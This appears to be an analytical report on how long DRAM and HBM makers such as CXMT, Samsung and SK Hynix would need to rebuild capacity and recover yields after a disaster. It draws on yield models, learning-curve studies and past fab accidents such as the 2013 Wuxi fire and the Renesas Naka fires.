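CXMT took about three years from its founding in 2016 to sell its first DRAM. In 2021 it had at most 2 percent of the world market. Its share of revenue reached 5 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 9 percent a year later. It made its first annual profit in 2025, about six years after its first sales.

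Money is no longer much of an obstacle for CXMT, which raised 66.6 billion yuan when it listed its shares in Shanghai in July 2026 and made a profit of 54.4 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) in the third quarter. The Korea Times cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that CXMT's capacity could reach 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, up from about 350,000 now.

CXMT has also improved its processes without EUV. In September it announced that its fifth-generation process was in mass production, with features in the memory array spaced 11.95 nanometres apart. The Business Times' *China's CXMT says new memory chip platform enters mass production* (2026) reports that CXMT used quadruple patterning. In the usual version of this technique, the fab prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. The remaining film forms twice as many lines, and repeating the steps doubles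 the number again.

An immersion scanner can print features with a half-pitch of about 38 nanometres in one exposure. Dividing by four gives 9.5 nanometres, so CXMT could reach 11.95 nanometres without EUV if that figure is also a half-pitch. CXMT said the new process fits at least 50 percent more chips on a wafer than the previous one, but this count includes chips that don't work.

CXMT's marketing chief claimed that the process matches the most advanced ones in mass production elsewhere. That may be true of feature size, but the company still has trouble with yields, especially in HBM.

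### CXMT's HBM

CXMT is trying to produce HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. In late October, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) put its yield at 20 to 30 percent. *Дерзкий новичок из Китая взялся за выпуск передовой памяти для ИИ-ускорителей* (CNews, 2026), relaying a Reuters report, puts SK Hynix's at about 70 percent. At those rates, CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many units as SK Hynix to get the same number of working ones.

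According to the Reuters report, limited production was expected to begin within two months. One source said the product performs more like SK Hynix's HBM3, the previous generation. Chinese AI companies may buy it anyway, because they have few legal alternatives. Huawei and three other Chinese AI chip designers raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent in September, partly because HBM had become so expensive for them.

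Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that mass production could follow in 2027. Risk production means making early batches before the process is fully proven. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in March 2024, so CXMT would be about three years behind. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of 25 November. Huawei sells accelerators with own-brand HBM but has not said who makes it.

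CXMT therefore became a large DRAM maker several years before it could supply much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI accelerators, partly because it started late on HBM and partly because of the controls. A Chinese company rebuilding after a disaster might likewise restore ordinary DRAM production long before HBM production.

### How much Chinese toolmakers could replace

China's toolmakers have improved a lot in the past five years. ChinaTalk judges that their etching and deposition tools are at or near the level that advanced chips require. Chinese toolmakers also helped CXMT develop critical steps of its fifth-generation process. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese officials were requiring chipmakers to use Chinese tools for at least half of the equipment in new capacity.

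Large orders help Chinese toolmakers improve, because they learn from problems that appear only in production. The MATCH Act could speed up their progress by leaving Chinese fabs with fewer foreign tools to choose from.

But the growth of CXMT and YMTC overstates what Chinese tools can do alone. Chinese chipmakers bought foreign equipment heavily while they still could, and many of those machines still run in fabs that now count as evidence of Chinese self-reliance. China provided more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024, a share the company expects to fall to about 20 percent this year. ChinaTalk also warns that Chinese tools may process fewer wafers an hour, and that their makers could not quickly build enough to replace all of Tokyo Electron's machines.

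Lithography is by far China's weakest area in chipmaking equipment. The country has no EUV scanner in production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted it to make them by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even after that, the machine may need years of further development before it can run day and night in a fab.

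CXMT's current production lines don't use EUV, so the lack of immersion scanners would be a more immediate problem for a rebuild than the lack of EUV scanners. The Shanghai company SMEE has developed an immersion scanner, but in April Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that any fab was using it in production. Judging by Samsung's order for P5, a large memory fab needs dozens of lithography tools besides EUV scanners.

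If CXMT lost a large fab today, it could apply for Dutch licences to buy new immersion scanners, or move some from its surviving fabs and accept lower output there. It could also rebuild with an older process that needs fewer of them. If the MATCH Act cuts CXMT off from new foreign scanners, how soon it could resume making its most advanced DRAM would depend largely on when SMEE can build reliable machines in quantity. Public records don't provide a sound basis for estimating that date.

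## Bringing the yield back

A rebuilt memory line can have every tool in place and still produce mostly faulty chips. A company that kept its engineers and records would probably need one to two years to bring yield back to normal, or perhaps half a year if it could copy a similar line elsewhere. HBM takes longer than ordinary DRAM because the chips also have to survive stacking and pass each customer's tests, although some of that testing can happen while yield is still rising.

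### Why so many early chips fail

A DRAM cell has a transistor and a capacitor. Engineers have made the capacitor taller and thinner so that more cells fit on a chip and each still holds enough charge. Zakaria puts the capacitor's height at about 40 times its width in the 1x generation, and the ratio has risen since. If the hole for the capacitor tilts or narrows on the way down, the capacitor may hold too little charge, touch its neighbour or miss its transistor.

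The connections inside the cell are just as delicate. To make them, engineers have to etch through several materials and reach the right part of the transistor without hitting the buried control wire beside it. Even a correctly shaped cell can be unreadable if the wire that carries its signal, or the amplifier that detects it, is slightly out of specification. Patel and colleagues estimate that a speck of dust can carry 10,000 times as much charge as one cell.

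Other steps have similarly narrow limits. According to AIChE, an exposure that is wrong by a fraction of a second blurs the pattern and can ruin the whole wafer. On a new line, engineers have to find good settings for every tool, and two tools of the same model may need slightly different ones.

A modern DRAM chip has billions of cells, and very few chips leave the line with all of them working, so designers add spare rows and columns. A tester finds the faulty cells and sets small fuses on the chip so that it uses a spare row in place of a bad one. This rescues many chips with a few scattered faults, but not those with more bad rows than spares or with faults in the surrounding circuits that all the cells share.

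Small errors add up over a long process. If a chip goes through 1,000 steps, and each step has a 99.9 percent chance of leaving it undamaged, the chance that it survives all of them is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37 percent. At 99.99 percent per step, it is about 90 percent. Improving each step by less than a tenth of a percentage point therefore more than doubles the number of good chips.

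Real steps vary more than this. A few difficult ones usually cause most of the losses, and crews can redo some steps, for example by stripping off a badly exposed coating and printing the pattern again.

### Counting defects

Fabs usually track defects per square centimetre. If fatal defects fall at random, and a single one is enough to ruin a chip, a simple formula called the Poisson model gives the yield:

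**Y = exp(−AD)**

A is the area of the chip and D is the density of fatal defects. Their product is the average number of fatal defects per chip, and the formula gives the share of chips with none.

The DRAM chips in an HBM stack are roughly 1 square centimetre each. At that size, the yield is 37 percent with one fatal defect per square centimetre and 90 percent with 0.1. A standard wafer holds about 640 such chips, so this reduction in defects raises the number of good ones from about 235 to 580. Smaller chips have higher yields at the same defect density. With one fatal defect per square centimetre, a chip of half a square centimetre has a yield of 61 percent.

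The model has several weaknesses:

- Defects tend to cluster, for example along a scratch. Several may hit a chip that was already ruined, so more of the other chips survive. A common correction is Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means stronger clustering. With one defect per chip on average and α at 2, the yield is 44 percent instead of 37.
- Spare rows make many defects harmless. D should count only the ones that repair can't fix.
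- Some faults aren't random at all. A wrong setting can spoil the same part of every chip, and faults of this kind are common on a new line, so the model works better once engineers have corrected the worst of them.
- Chips can also be too slow or lose their charge too quickly, without any visible defect.

The formula also leaves out wafers that never reach the end of the production line and chips that fail during assembly. Intel (1998), in its own technology journal, put the share of good chips on finished wafers at 40 percent in 1975 and 85 percent in 1997. Over the same period, the share of wafers that got through the line rose from 40 to 90 percent, and the yield at assembly and testing rose from 90 to 99 percent. Multiplying the three gives an overall yield of 14 percent in 1975 and 76 percent in 1997. Companies seldom explain which of these losses a published yield accounts for, so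 two fabs' figures may not be comparable.

### How long the improvement takes

To raise yield, engineers find a cause of failure, change something and see whether the next chips are better. Each wafer takes three to four months to make, so they can complete about 3.5 of these cycles a year. The table is based on an assumed 30 percent cut in defect density per cycle, with months counted from the first finished wafers.

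| Full cycles | Months | Defects per square cm | Yield of a 1 square cm chip |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 37% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.70 | 50% |
| 2 | 7 | 0.49 | 61% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.34 | 71% |
| 4 | 14 | 0.24 | 79% |
| 5 | 17 | 0.17 | 85% |
| 6 | 21 | 0.12 | 89% |
| 7 | 24 | 0.08 | 92% |

The defect density falls below 0.1 after seven cycles, or two years. But most of the gain comes early, and after ten months each wafer yields more than three quarters of the final number of good chips. Estimates of the time to "normal yield" can therefore differ by about seven months, depending on whether normal means 80 or 90 percent.

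The result also depends heavily on the 30 percent reduction in defect density per cycle. The line would need four cycles, or 14 months, if each cycle halved the density, but 15 cycles, or more than four years, if each reduced it by 15 percent. The starting density matters less. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) puts the yield of a new memory chip at as little as 10 percent, which corresponds to a density of 2.3. Starting there adds only two cycles, or about seven months.

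Two recent ramps suggest that 30 percent is a reasonable assumption. According to DonanımHaber's *Samsung HBM4’te yüzde 80 verimliliğe ulaştı*, Samsung's HBM4 yield was below 60 percent when mass production began in February 2026 and close to 80 percent about six months later. If the Poisson formula applied to whole stacks, fatal defects would have fallen by about 38 percent per cycle. For Intel's 18A, a logic process, Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* cites an Intel figure of 7 percent improvement a month. If that means 7 percent of the current yield, a line at 37 percent would reach 61 percent in about seven and a half months, almost the same as in the table. Both companies had all their staff and existing fabs, so a company recovering from a disaster might well be slower.

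Engineers can shorten the work with partial test runs. They put some wafers through only the few dozen steps that make one part of the chip, such as the capacitor holes, then cut the wafers open or measure test patterns on them. This can take days or weeks instead of months. If four of the seven improvements came from partial runs of a month each, the total would fall from 24 months to about 14. Engineers still need full runs because some faults appear only when steps far apart in the process affect each other, or when a tester measures how long a finished cell holds its charge.

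A new line may also process wafers faster because it is nearly empty. In a busy fab, batches of wafers spend part of their three or four months in production waiting for tools.

Engineers can test several ideas at once by dividing a batch of wafers and giving each part a different setting. But yield also varies for unrelated reasons, which can hide the effect of the change. Bohn (1995), in *The Impact of Process Noise on VLSI Process Improvement*, studied yield data from five fabs and found that those with less random variation had more potential to learn. In a related article, Bohn (1995) reported a four- to tenfold difference in this variation between plants, depending on how he measured it. If the standard deviation doubles, engineers need about four times as many wafers to detect the same improvement. A rebuilt fab with unfamiliar tools and new operators may have a lot of random variation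 when it has the most to learn.

### Stacking the chips

HBM production has a second set of losses. To build a 12-layer stack, the maker joins 12 DRAM chips on top of a base chip, which carries signals in and out. If each joining step succeeds 99 percent of the time, 89 percent of the stacks work, but at 95 percent per step, only 54 percent do.

| Success at each step | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
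|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

One bad joint can waste every good chip in a stack. Makers test the chips before stacking them, but some faults get through. If one in a hundred chips has a fault that testing missed, and each joining step succeeds 99 percent of the time, about 79 percent of 12-layer stacks would work.

This calculation suits Samsung and Micron, which bond chips one at a time. It may be misleading for SK Hynix, because heating the whole stack at once makes the joints more likely to succeed or fail together. Thin chips can also warp in SK Hynix's process, so the company added a temporary bonding step to prevent this. It developed its moulding compound over several years with a Japanese supplier, Namics, which according to Zakaria sells the compound only to SK Hynix. Another company that copied the method would need a compound suited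 to its own process.

SK Hynix buys the base chip for HBM4 from TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, while Samsung makes its own in a logic process. A disaster at an SK Hynix memory site would therefore leave its supply of base chips intact, but a wider disaster at Samsung could stop production of both memory and base chips.

Shorter stacks are easier to make, so a maker recovering from a disaster might restart with eight layers instead of 12. Each stack would hold a third less memory if made from the same chips, but at 95 percent success per step, 66 percent of the stacks would work instead of 54 percent. Each stack would also use fewer chips, so the maker would get even more stacks from a given supply of DRAM. *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies aim to ship eight-layer HBM4 in volume in the second quarter of 2027, while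 Nvidia reconsiders the memory for its next accelerators.

### Getting a customer's approval

Accelerator makers test HBM closely because it sits beside a hot and very expensive processor. Zakaria describes HBM failures as the leading cause of failures in AI chips. A customer may first test the bare chips, then the complete stack, then the stack packaged with the processor. If the product fails because of its DRAM, the memory maker has to find the cause, change the design or process, and make new wafers. One failed attempt can therefore add a full production cycle of three or four months, plus the time for stacking and new tests.

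Samsung went through this with HBM3E while all its fabs were intact. It finished developing a 12-layer version in February 2024, but that version repeatedly failed Nvidia's tests. SamMobile (2025) attributes the failures to heat. Nvidia approved Samsung's eight-layer version only for the less powerful accelerators it sold in China.

Samsung's bare chips reportedly passed Nvidia's validation in May 2025, but the complete product failed for the third time in June, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Stumbles Again on NVIDIA’s 12-Hi HBM3E Validation* (2025). By then Jun Young-hyun, who ran Samsung's chip business, had reportedly told engineers to rework the design of the underlying 1a DRAM after he met Nvidia's leaders early that year. Nvidia approved the 12-layer product in September 2025, about 19 months after Samsung had completed development, as Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics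 Passes NVIDIA HBM3E Quality Certification... Supply Resumes After 19 Months* reports.

SK Hynix had begun mass-producing 12-layer HBM3E a year earlier, and Micron had followed in early 2025, so Samsung's late approval was worth less. RCR Wireless' *Samsung secures Nvidia approval for HBM3E chips* expected Samsung's first shipments to be fairly small because Nvidia already had two other suppliers.

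The 19 months are a poor estimate of how long a rebuilt line would wait for customer approval. Samsung was trying to get a new product approved and had to change its design, whereas a company that restored an old line could make a product its customers already knew. Those customers would still want to check chips from the new site, but a review of the company's data and some samples might be enough if it could show that the new line matched the old one. Samsung also sold HBM3E to AMD and Broadcom while Nvidia was rejecting it.

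Samsung did much better with HBM4. Its chips passed Nvidia's and AMD's final tests in January 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung nears mass production of next-gen HBM4 chips*, and began shipping in February. *Samsung races ahead of SK hynix with HBM4 rollout to Nvidia* (Lee, 2026) reports Samsung's statement that it had needed no redesign. This time SK Hynix had to change its chips. It had announced in September 2025 that HBM4 development was complete, but volume production slipped to the third quarter of 2026, about 10 to 12 months later.

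Industry sources told The Korea Herald that customers had also changed their requirements, and now wanted higher speeds and would accept higher temperatures. One expert said that Samsung's chips reached 10.7 gigabits per second, above Nvidia's requirement of 10, while SK Hynix's reached about 8.3 and Micron's about 8. In a severe shortage, accelerator makers might relax some requirements again to get more memory, though they could do little about stacks that overheat or fail early.

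Samsung started mass production of HBM4 with fewer than 60 percent of its stacks working, which also shows that approval doesn't have to wait for good yields. A recovery estimate should therefore overlap qualification with yield improvement, and add time only if the customer is likely to reject the first samples.

### What earlier DRAM makers learned

Irwin and Klenow studied quarterly data from 1974 to 1992 on 32 DRAM companies and seven generations of chips, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. On average, a company's production cost per chip fell by about 20 percent each time its experience doubled. Most of this saving came from better yield. In 1982, yield losses accounted for about 80 percent of the cost of a 64-kilobit chip.

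They counted a company's experience as its own total output so far, plus a fraction of everyone else's. A fraction of about 0.3 fitted the data best, so a company learned roughly three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one made by a rival. It learned no more from rivals in its own country than from foreign ones. But all the other companies together usually made more than three times as much as any one company, so they added more to its experience than its own output did.

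The 20 percent rule fits the defect model quite well. If the cost of processing a wafer stays the same, raising yield from 37 to 90 percent cuts the cost of a good chip by 59 percent. Under the rule, four successive reductions of 20 percent give the same result, and they require total output to double four times, to 16 times its starting level.

How long yield takes to recover depends on how fast production grows. If a line made the same number of wafers every month, its total output would double by month two, then again by months four, eight and sixteen, so the yield improvement that comes with each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. A line that keeps adding tools reaches each doubling sooner. Late tool deliveries can therefore limit the number of wafers a rebuilt fab makes and also slow its rise in yield.

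The estimates are limited because companies don't publish their production costs, so Irwin and Klenow had to infer them from prices, market shares and a model of competition. Their data are also more than 30 years old. A later study, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found smaller learning effects in DRAM after allowing for companies that make several products at once. It also found that learning was fastest early in a product's life, which is consistent with the table above.

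*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) offers a newer comparison, using data from 2004 to 2019 that exclude memory. It estimates a learning rate of 22 percent, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. It also estimates that producers learn about seven times as much from their own output as from the same amount made in other countries. But the rate falls to 12 percent if the model leaves out learning from other countries, and to 4 percent if it also leaves out what producers learn from their other technologies. Rates of around 20 percent are therefore plausible, but they depend a good deal on the assumptions.

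Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of DRAM helped sizeably with the next in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved to 64-kilobit chips, seven companies entered the market and five left. Today's processes are much harder, and only four large makers remain, so newcomers probably face higher barriers than the old data suggest. Still, a company rebuilding a 1b line with 1c tools shouldn't assume that all its 1b experience will carry over. The 1c process would eventually produce more bits per wafer, but the familiar 1b process would probably reach a good yield sooner.

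### Copying a working fab

Irwin and Klenow had no data on individual plants, so they couldn't measure how much learning passes between a company's plants. They cite a study of Japanese chipmakers which found that learning passed only partly between plants, because yields depended on local conditions. But they also cite a more successful case at IBM, which made 64-kilobit memory in both Germany and Vermont. Its engineers regularly compared the causes of bad chips at the two sites, and yields improved at both.

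Intel developed the best-known method for passing on this kind of knowledge. In the 1980s its yields dropped every time it moved a new process from development to a production fab. Engineers at the new site usually bought newer tools and adjusted the recipe, hoping to improve it. For one generation of chips, the production fabs needed about a year to match the original yield. *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (Gasser, 1998) also blamed engineers' uncontrolled changes for limiting output.

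Under Intel's "Copy Exactly" method, engineers had to reproduce everything that might affect the chips, including tools, suppliers, plumbing and staff training. They compared the new line with the old one, starting with gas flows and temperatures, then the result of each step, then test structures and finally the chips. If something didn't match, they had to find the cause rather than compensate by adjusting another setting, which might create a new problem elsewhere.

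Exact copying makes faults much easier to trace. In one transfer, engineers found a subtle problem in the chips' metal wiring. Since almost everything else was identical, there were only two possible causes, and within a week they traced the problem to a typing error in a recipe. When Intel used exact copying for its 0.5-micron process, two new fabs matched the yield of the original line from the start.

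Engineers copy even the pipes and bends because they don't always know which details matter. David Mowery, an economist at Berkeley, argued at a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) that Intel copied whole systems because nobody fully understood the process. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* supports the general idea, finding that new processes did better when the development and production sites had the same equipment and were close together. Some knowledge was still specific to the original site and didn't transfer.

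A company that lost one of several similar fabs could use a surviving one as its model. It could compare measurements tool by tool, send over experienced staff and move half-finished wafers between sites to find which part of the process was failing. SK Hynix had some of these advantages at M15X, where it started production quickly with its established 1b process. Customers would also have less to check if the two lines matched.

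Exact copying may be impossible after a disaster, though, because toolmakers replace their models every few years and the owner may have to accept whichever tools are available soonest. Copying would also take engineers away from the surviving fab. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that introducing a new process slowed improvement in existing ones for this reason. In a shortage, a company might hesitate to risk even a small drop in yield at a fab that was still producing.

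A disaster across South Korea could leave Samsung with no working DRAM fab to copy when it rebuilds, because it makes its DRAM there. SK Hynix would still have its fab in Wuxi, but that fab has no EUV scanners, so it could be only a partial guide to rebuilding an advanced line. Micron is better protected because it makes DRAM in several countries.

### If the know-how is gone too

A company with good backups would still have its chip designs, recipes, tool settings, maintenance schedules and years of measurements showing what each kind of fault looks like. Without these records, even experienced engineers would have to rediscover thousands of settings.

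But records leave out much of what engineers know. An engineer may recognise a pattern of bad chips and remember which tool caused it last time, or know that two settings have to change together. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 2001) argues that a new process succeeds when a company can reproduce complex routines, which depend on groups of people who have worked together. CXMT obtained a large archive from Qimonda but still needed a Qimonda veteran to help use it.

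The defect model gives a rough idea of how much these losses might matter. The starting densities and rates of improvement in this table are guesses, and the times again run from the first finished wafers.

| What survives | Starting defects per square cm | Reduction per cycle | Time to reach 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Engineers, records and a matching fab | 0.2 | 30% | 7 months |
| Engineers and records | 1 | 30% | 2 years |
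| Records, but few of the engineers | 2 | 20% | 4 years |

The first case may even be pessimistic if the copy is very good, since Intel's new fabs matched the old ones immediately. The last case is the least certain. A company could speed up the work by hiring engineers from rivals or bringing back retired ones, but if several makers had lost people in the same disaster, they would compete for the same few specialists.

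If the engineers, records and matching fabs were all gone, this calculation wouldn't apply, because the company would have no working process to improve. It would have to license one or develop its own before it could make a useful wafer. Irwin and Klenow's results suggest that knowledge held by other companies would help, but much of it would reach the company only if rivals agreed to share it or their engineers changed jobs. Fujian Jinhua, which lost its process developer and its suppliers' engineers, took years to get chips onto the market.

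## How long damaged fabs have taken to recover

Accidents at fabs are a useful check on estimates based on schedules and yield models. Fabs that lost only power or a batch of wafers have usually returned to normal within days or weeks. Those that lost some machines, or the use of their cleanrooms, took three to seven months. UICC, a Taiwanese fab that lost all its equipment in a fire, took more than two years to start commercial production.

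The table lists the main accidents in rough order of severity. Unless the table gives a different endpoint, full capacity means that the line could again process its normal number of wafers, although the finished chips come later.

| Case | What was lost | Restart | Full capacity | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan earthquake, 2024 | Some wafers; tools stopped | Hours | 3 days | Power stayed on |
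| Kioxia, Japan, 2022 | Contaminated wafers | Not clear | About 5 weeks | Tools and buildings intact |
| Samsung, Austin, 2021 | Power and water; 71,000 wafers affected | Nearly a month | 90% after 6 weeks | Advance warning |
| Renesas, Naka, 2021 | 23 machines; cleanroom contaminated | 29 days | 97 days | Up to 1,600 outside workers a day |
| SK Hynix, Wuxi, 2013 | Many machines; cleanrooms contaminated | 3 days for a small part | About 5 months | Tools and capacity from Korean fabs |
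| Renesas, Naka, 2011 | Cleanrooms and tools damaged by earthquake | 82 days | Over 6 months (supply) | Up to 2,500 outside workers a day |
| UICC, Hsinchu, 1997 | All equipment | 27–39 months (commercial production) | Later | UMC's other fabs |
| Asahi Kasei Microdevices, Nobeoka, 2020 | Whole fab | None after 16 months | None after 16 months | Other companies' fabs |

### Power cuts, earthquakes and bad materials

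In February 2021, a winter storm brought down the Texas grid and cut off power and water to Samsung's fab in Austin. Samsung knew the cut was coming and had time to prepare, but the fab was still offline for nearly a month, according to Business Today. SamMobile reports that it had reached only 90 percent of its capacity by the end of March, about six weeks after the cut. Just after the storm, TrendForce had expected a return to full operation after "at least one week", Evertiq reported. Texan data centres came through the same storm well, according to Data Center Dynamics.

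A fab restarts slowly because its staff can't assume that anything still works as it did before. NXP, which also has fabs in Austin, says that losing a utility for a fraction of a second is enough to pause a fab's systems, and that staff must then recheck the equipment and the wafers. When NXP lost every utility, it had to shut down both of its Austin sites completely for the first time in more than 30 years there. After a shutdown, engineers often run test wafers through each tool and study the results before using it to process wafers for sale.

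Advanced fabs probably take longer to restart. Danish Faruqui of the consultancy Fab Economics told Business Today that a fab making 28-nanometre chips might need two weeks to return to full production after a seven-day strike, while a 3-nanometre fab might need four to six. These are one expert's estimates for logic chips, but advanced DRAM also has a long manufacturing process with tight tolerances. Samsung's Austin fab made logic chips at 14 to 65 nanometres, which weren't especially advanced even in 2021.

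The April 2024 earthquake in Taiwan did much less harm than its strength might suggest. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #UMC* reports that TSMC, UMC and Powerchip halted some lines, apparently as a precaution. TSMC said it had more than 70 percent of its tools running again within 10 hours and all of them by the end of the third day. Its EUV scanners were undamaged and it had no power cuts.

Micron's DRAM fabs in Taiwan took longer to recover. Eight days after the earthquake, the company said they were not yet back to full production, though it had found no permanent damage. It expected to lose up to a mid-single-digit percentage of one quarter's DRAM supply. A 5 percent loss would equal four or five days of Micron's total DRAM output.

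Taiwan's earlier earthquake, in September 1999, shows how much the power supply matters. UMC took 11 days to restore production, according to the Taipei Times (1999). UMC's annual report for 2003, reproduced by CapEdge, attributes the stoppage largely to a power cut and says the company then needed several more days to return to full operation.

Contamination can stop a fab without visible damage. In early 2022, impure materials spoiled wafers at two Japanese sites where Kioxia makes NAND with Western Digital. Western Digital announced in early March that operations were back to normal, about five weeks after the problem began. It estimated the loss at about seven exabytes (seven billion gigabytes) of storage.

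### The fire at Wuxi

The 4 September 2013 fire at SK Hynix's Wuxi plant is the most useful case for memory because it hit a large DRAM fab and the trade press followed the recovery closely. Munich Re's *Catastrophic error* describes a fire on that date at an unnamed Asian memory maker, and the other details also match Wuxi. Firefighters and sprinklers put out the fire in just under four hours, and it burnt only small areas of the cleanrooms.

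Smoke and soot did much more harm. The two cleanrooms held more than 1,400 pieces of equipment, and fire, smoke or corrosion damaged many of them. The power had also failed abruptly, so specialists had to check even the equipment that looked undamaged. Munich Re puts the cost of the damage and lost production at $860 million.

Reports differ on how soon SK Hynix's Wuxi fab restarted after the fire. *China fire rattles world chip supply chain* (2013) says partial production resumed after three days, while Kuo (2013), in *SK Hynix’s Wuxi Fab to Recover Fully from Fire Damage by Mid-January*, describes a month-long stop. The early restart can't have involved much of the plant, because Kuo puts its October capacity at only 30,000 wafers, down from 130,000 per month before the fire. Capacity rose to 70,000 in November, with a target of 100,000 for December.

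Kuo expected Wuxi to regain full capacity by mid-January 2014, which would bring output of finished chips back to normal only in early March. On 28 January, SK Hynix still expected production to return to normal at the end of the month, according to *SK Hynix Q4 net profit hit by plant fire* (2014). Wuxi therefore took nearly five months to regain its capacity, and output of finished chips took longer to recover.

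SK Hynix had several advantages. It sent hundreds of experts to Wuxi to clean the plant around the clock, and it replaced some of the damaged machines with ones from M11, a NAND fab in South Korea. New machines began arriving in December, three months after the fire, and suppliers agreed to install them in about three weeks instead of the usual four to six.

The company also moved production between its Korean fabs, in effect giving up some NAND to limit the loss of DRAM. It used part of M12, which normally made NAND, for DRAM, and M11's NAND output fell by 50,000 wafers a month. SK Hynix also chose not to rebuild the contaminated cleanroom completely, which saved time but left Kuo unsure whether yields would return to their earlier level.

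Worldwide DRAM supply fell by 10 percent in one month, according to Kuo, and contract prices for large buyers rose by nearly 20 percent between the fire and December. Before the fire, analysts had expected prices to fall in the second half of the year. Chai, of Digitimes Research, estimated that global DRAM capacity would be 5.7 percent lower in the fourth quarter than in the third. These effects were unusually severe for a single accident. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* compares chip prices after several disasters and finds that they rose by an average of 2.2 percent in the month of the disaster, and by 11 percent at most.

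The disruption lasted longer for some customers than for the fab. Munich Re describes an American company that was about to launch a games console and had only one supplier for its memory. The company bought chips at much higher prices, paid for air freight, and lost almost $500 million. Another customer with a long-term contract was still getting no chips in January, after production had restarted. Munich Re suspects the manufacturer may have preferred to sell them elsewhere at a higher price.

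### Renesas at Naka, 2011 and 2021

Renesas makes microcontrollers, small processors that control cars and other machines. Its factory at Naka in Japan has recovered from two disasters. The earthquake of March 2011 damaged the building, the cleanrooms and many of the tools. Carmakers urgently needed the chips, so they and other companies sent up to 2,500 people a day to help with repairs. Renesas restarted production on 1 June, earlier than first planned, and restored its supply of Naka's products by about the end of September, partly by making some of them elsewhere.

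The fire of 19 March 2021 was more limited. It affected 23 machines and spread soot through the N3 building's cleanroom. Up to 1,600 people a day came from suppliers, toolmakers and construction firms, according to Evertiq's *Renesas resumes operations at fire damaged facility*. They cleaned the room, including under the floor, and replaced the air filters. The cleanroom was working again on 9 April, eight days before production restarted.

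Renesas published unusually detailed figures for the rest of the recovery:

| Date | Days after the fire | Production capacity |
|---|---:|---:|
| 17 April | 29 | Just under 10% |
| End of May | 73 | 88% |
| 24 June | 97 | 100% |

In *UPDATE 6* (2021), Renesas aimed to restore 50 percent of capacity by the end of April and full capacity by the end of May. It finished a little over three weeks late. The last replacement machine, which polishes wafers flat, arrived on 27 May, and Renesas (2021) expected its start-up to take until mid-June. In *UPDATE 10* (2021), Renesas expected shipments to return to normal only in the third week of July, about four months after the fire.

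Evertiq's *Renesas to shift production from fire-hit Naka fab* reported that the estimated recovery time had grown from one month to about 100 days. The one-month figure seems to refer to restarting production, which Renesas did within a month, whereas the 100-day estimate was for getting shipments back to normal.

Renesas also did not have to replace every machine, because some of the new ones were faster and the fab could reach its old capacity with four fewer. The company moved some production to another of its plants. For products suitable for outsourcing, it expected that other lines could make 98 percent of two months' output.

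The Naka and Wuxi figures also allow a rough estimate of lost production. If Naka met its April target and capacity rose steadily between the published dates, it lost about 50 days' worth of output over 97 days. If Wuxi made almost nothing in the rest of September and met its December target, it lost about 300,000 wafers by the end of December. That is 2.3 months of normal output, close to DRAMeXchange's early estimate of at least two months. In both cases, the loss was about half of the fab's normal output for the recovery period. Multiplying normal output by the time to full capacity would therefore overstate the loss by roughly a factor of two.

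### Two fabs that burnt out

Asahi Kasei Microdevices (AKM) made chips at Nobeoka in Japan for audio equipment and other electronics. A fire in October 2020 burnt for three days, and part of the building collapsed on the second. Investigators and safety concerns delayed the clean-up. Evertiq's *Clean-up started at fire damaged AKM's Nobeoka plant* reports that AKM planned to start removing debris from the fifth floor in mid-April 2021, almost six months after the fire, once the police and fire department had agreed.

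AKM replaced its lost production with other companies' capacity instead of waiting for a new fab. Evertiq's *Renesas steps up and lends capacity to AKM after the fire* names Renesas as one of those companies, a few months before Renesas's own fire at Naka. AKM's parent company moved the plant's employees to other jobs and said that supplies of some products had resumed (Evertiq). In February 2022, 16 months after the fire, AKM still hadn't decided whether to rebuild (Strata-gee, 2022). Some of the chips had new model names by then, and customers probably had to replace their outstanding orders.

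AKM's choice made sense because other fabs could make its chips. A maker of advanced DRAM would find far fewer fabs that could make its chips, because its few rivals use different processes and have no idle production lines.

UICC was a joint venture between UMC and several North American chip companies. Its new fab in Hsinchu, Taiwan, was in early production when a fire started on 3 October 1997 and burnt for almost 36 hours. The fire destroyed all the chipmaking equipment, and UMC estimated the damage at about $421 million, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Fire destroys equipment at UICC fab in Hsinchu, Taiwan; production held up* (1998). Semiconductor Digest's *Chip industry workers deserve world-class fire safety* (1998) describes the building as "apparently gutted".

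UMC restored the fab. Its 2003 annual report lists commercial production at Fab 8D from 2000 and says that a 1997 fire had substantially damaged the fab and delayed its start. The report doesn't call it UICC, but Fab 8D came from one of UMC's joint ventures, the date of the fire fits, and UMC absorbed UICC in January 2000, according to UMC (2000). Commercial production therefore began between 27 and 39 months after the fire.

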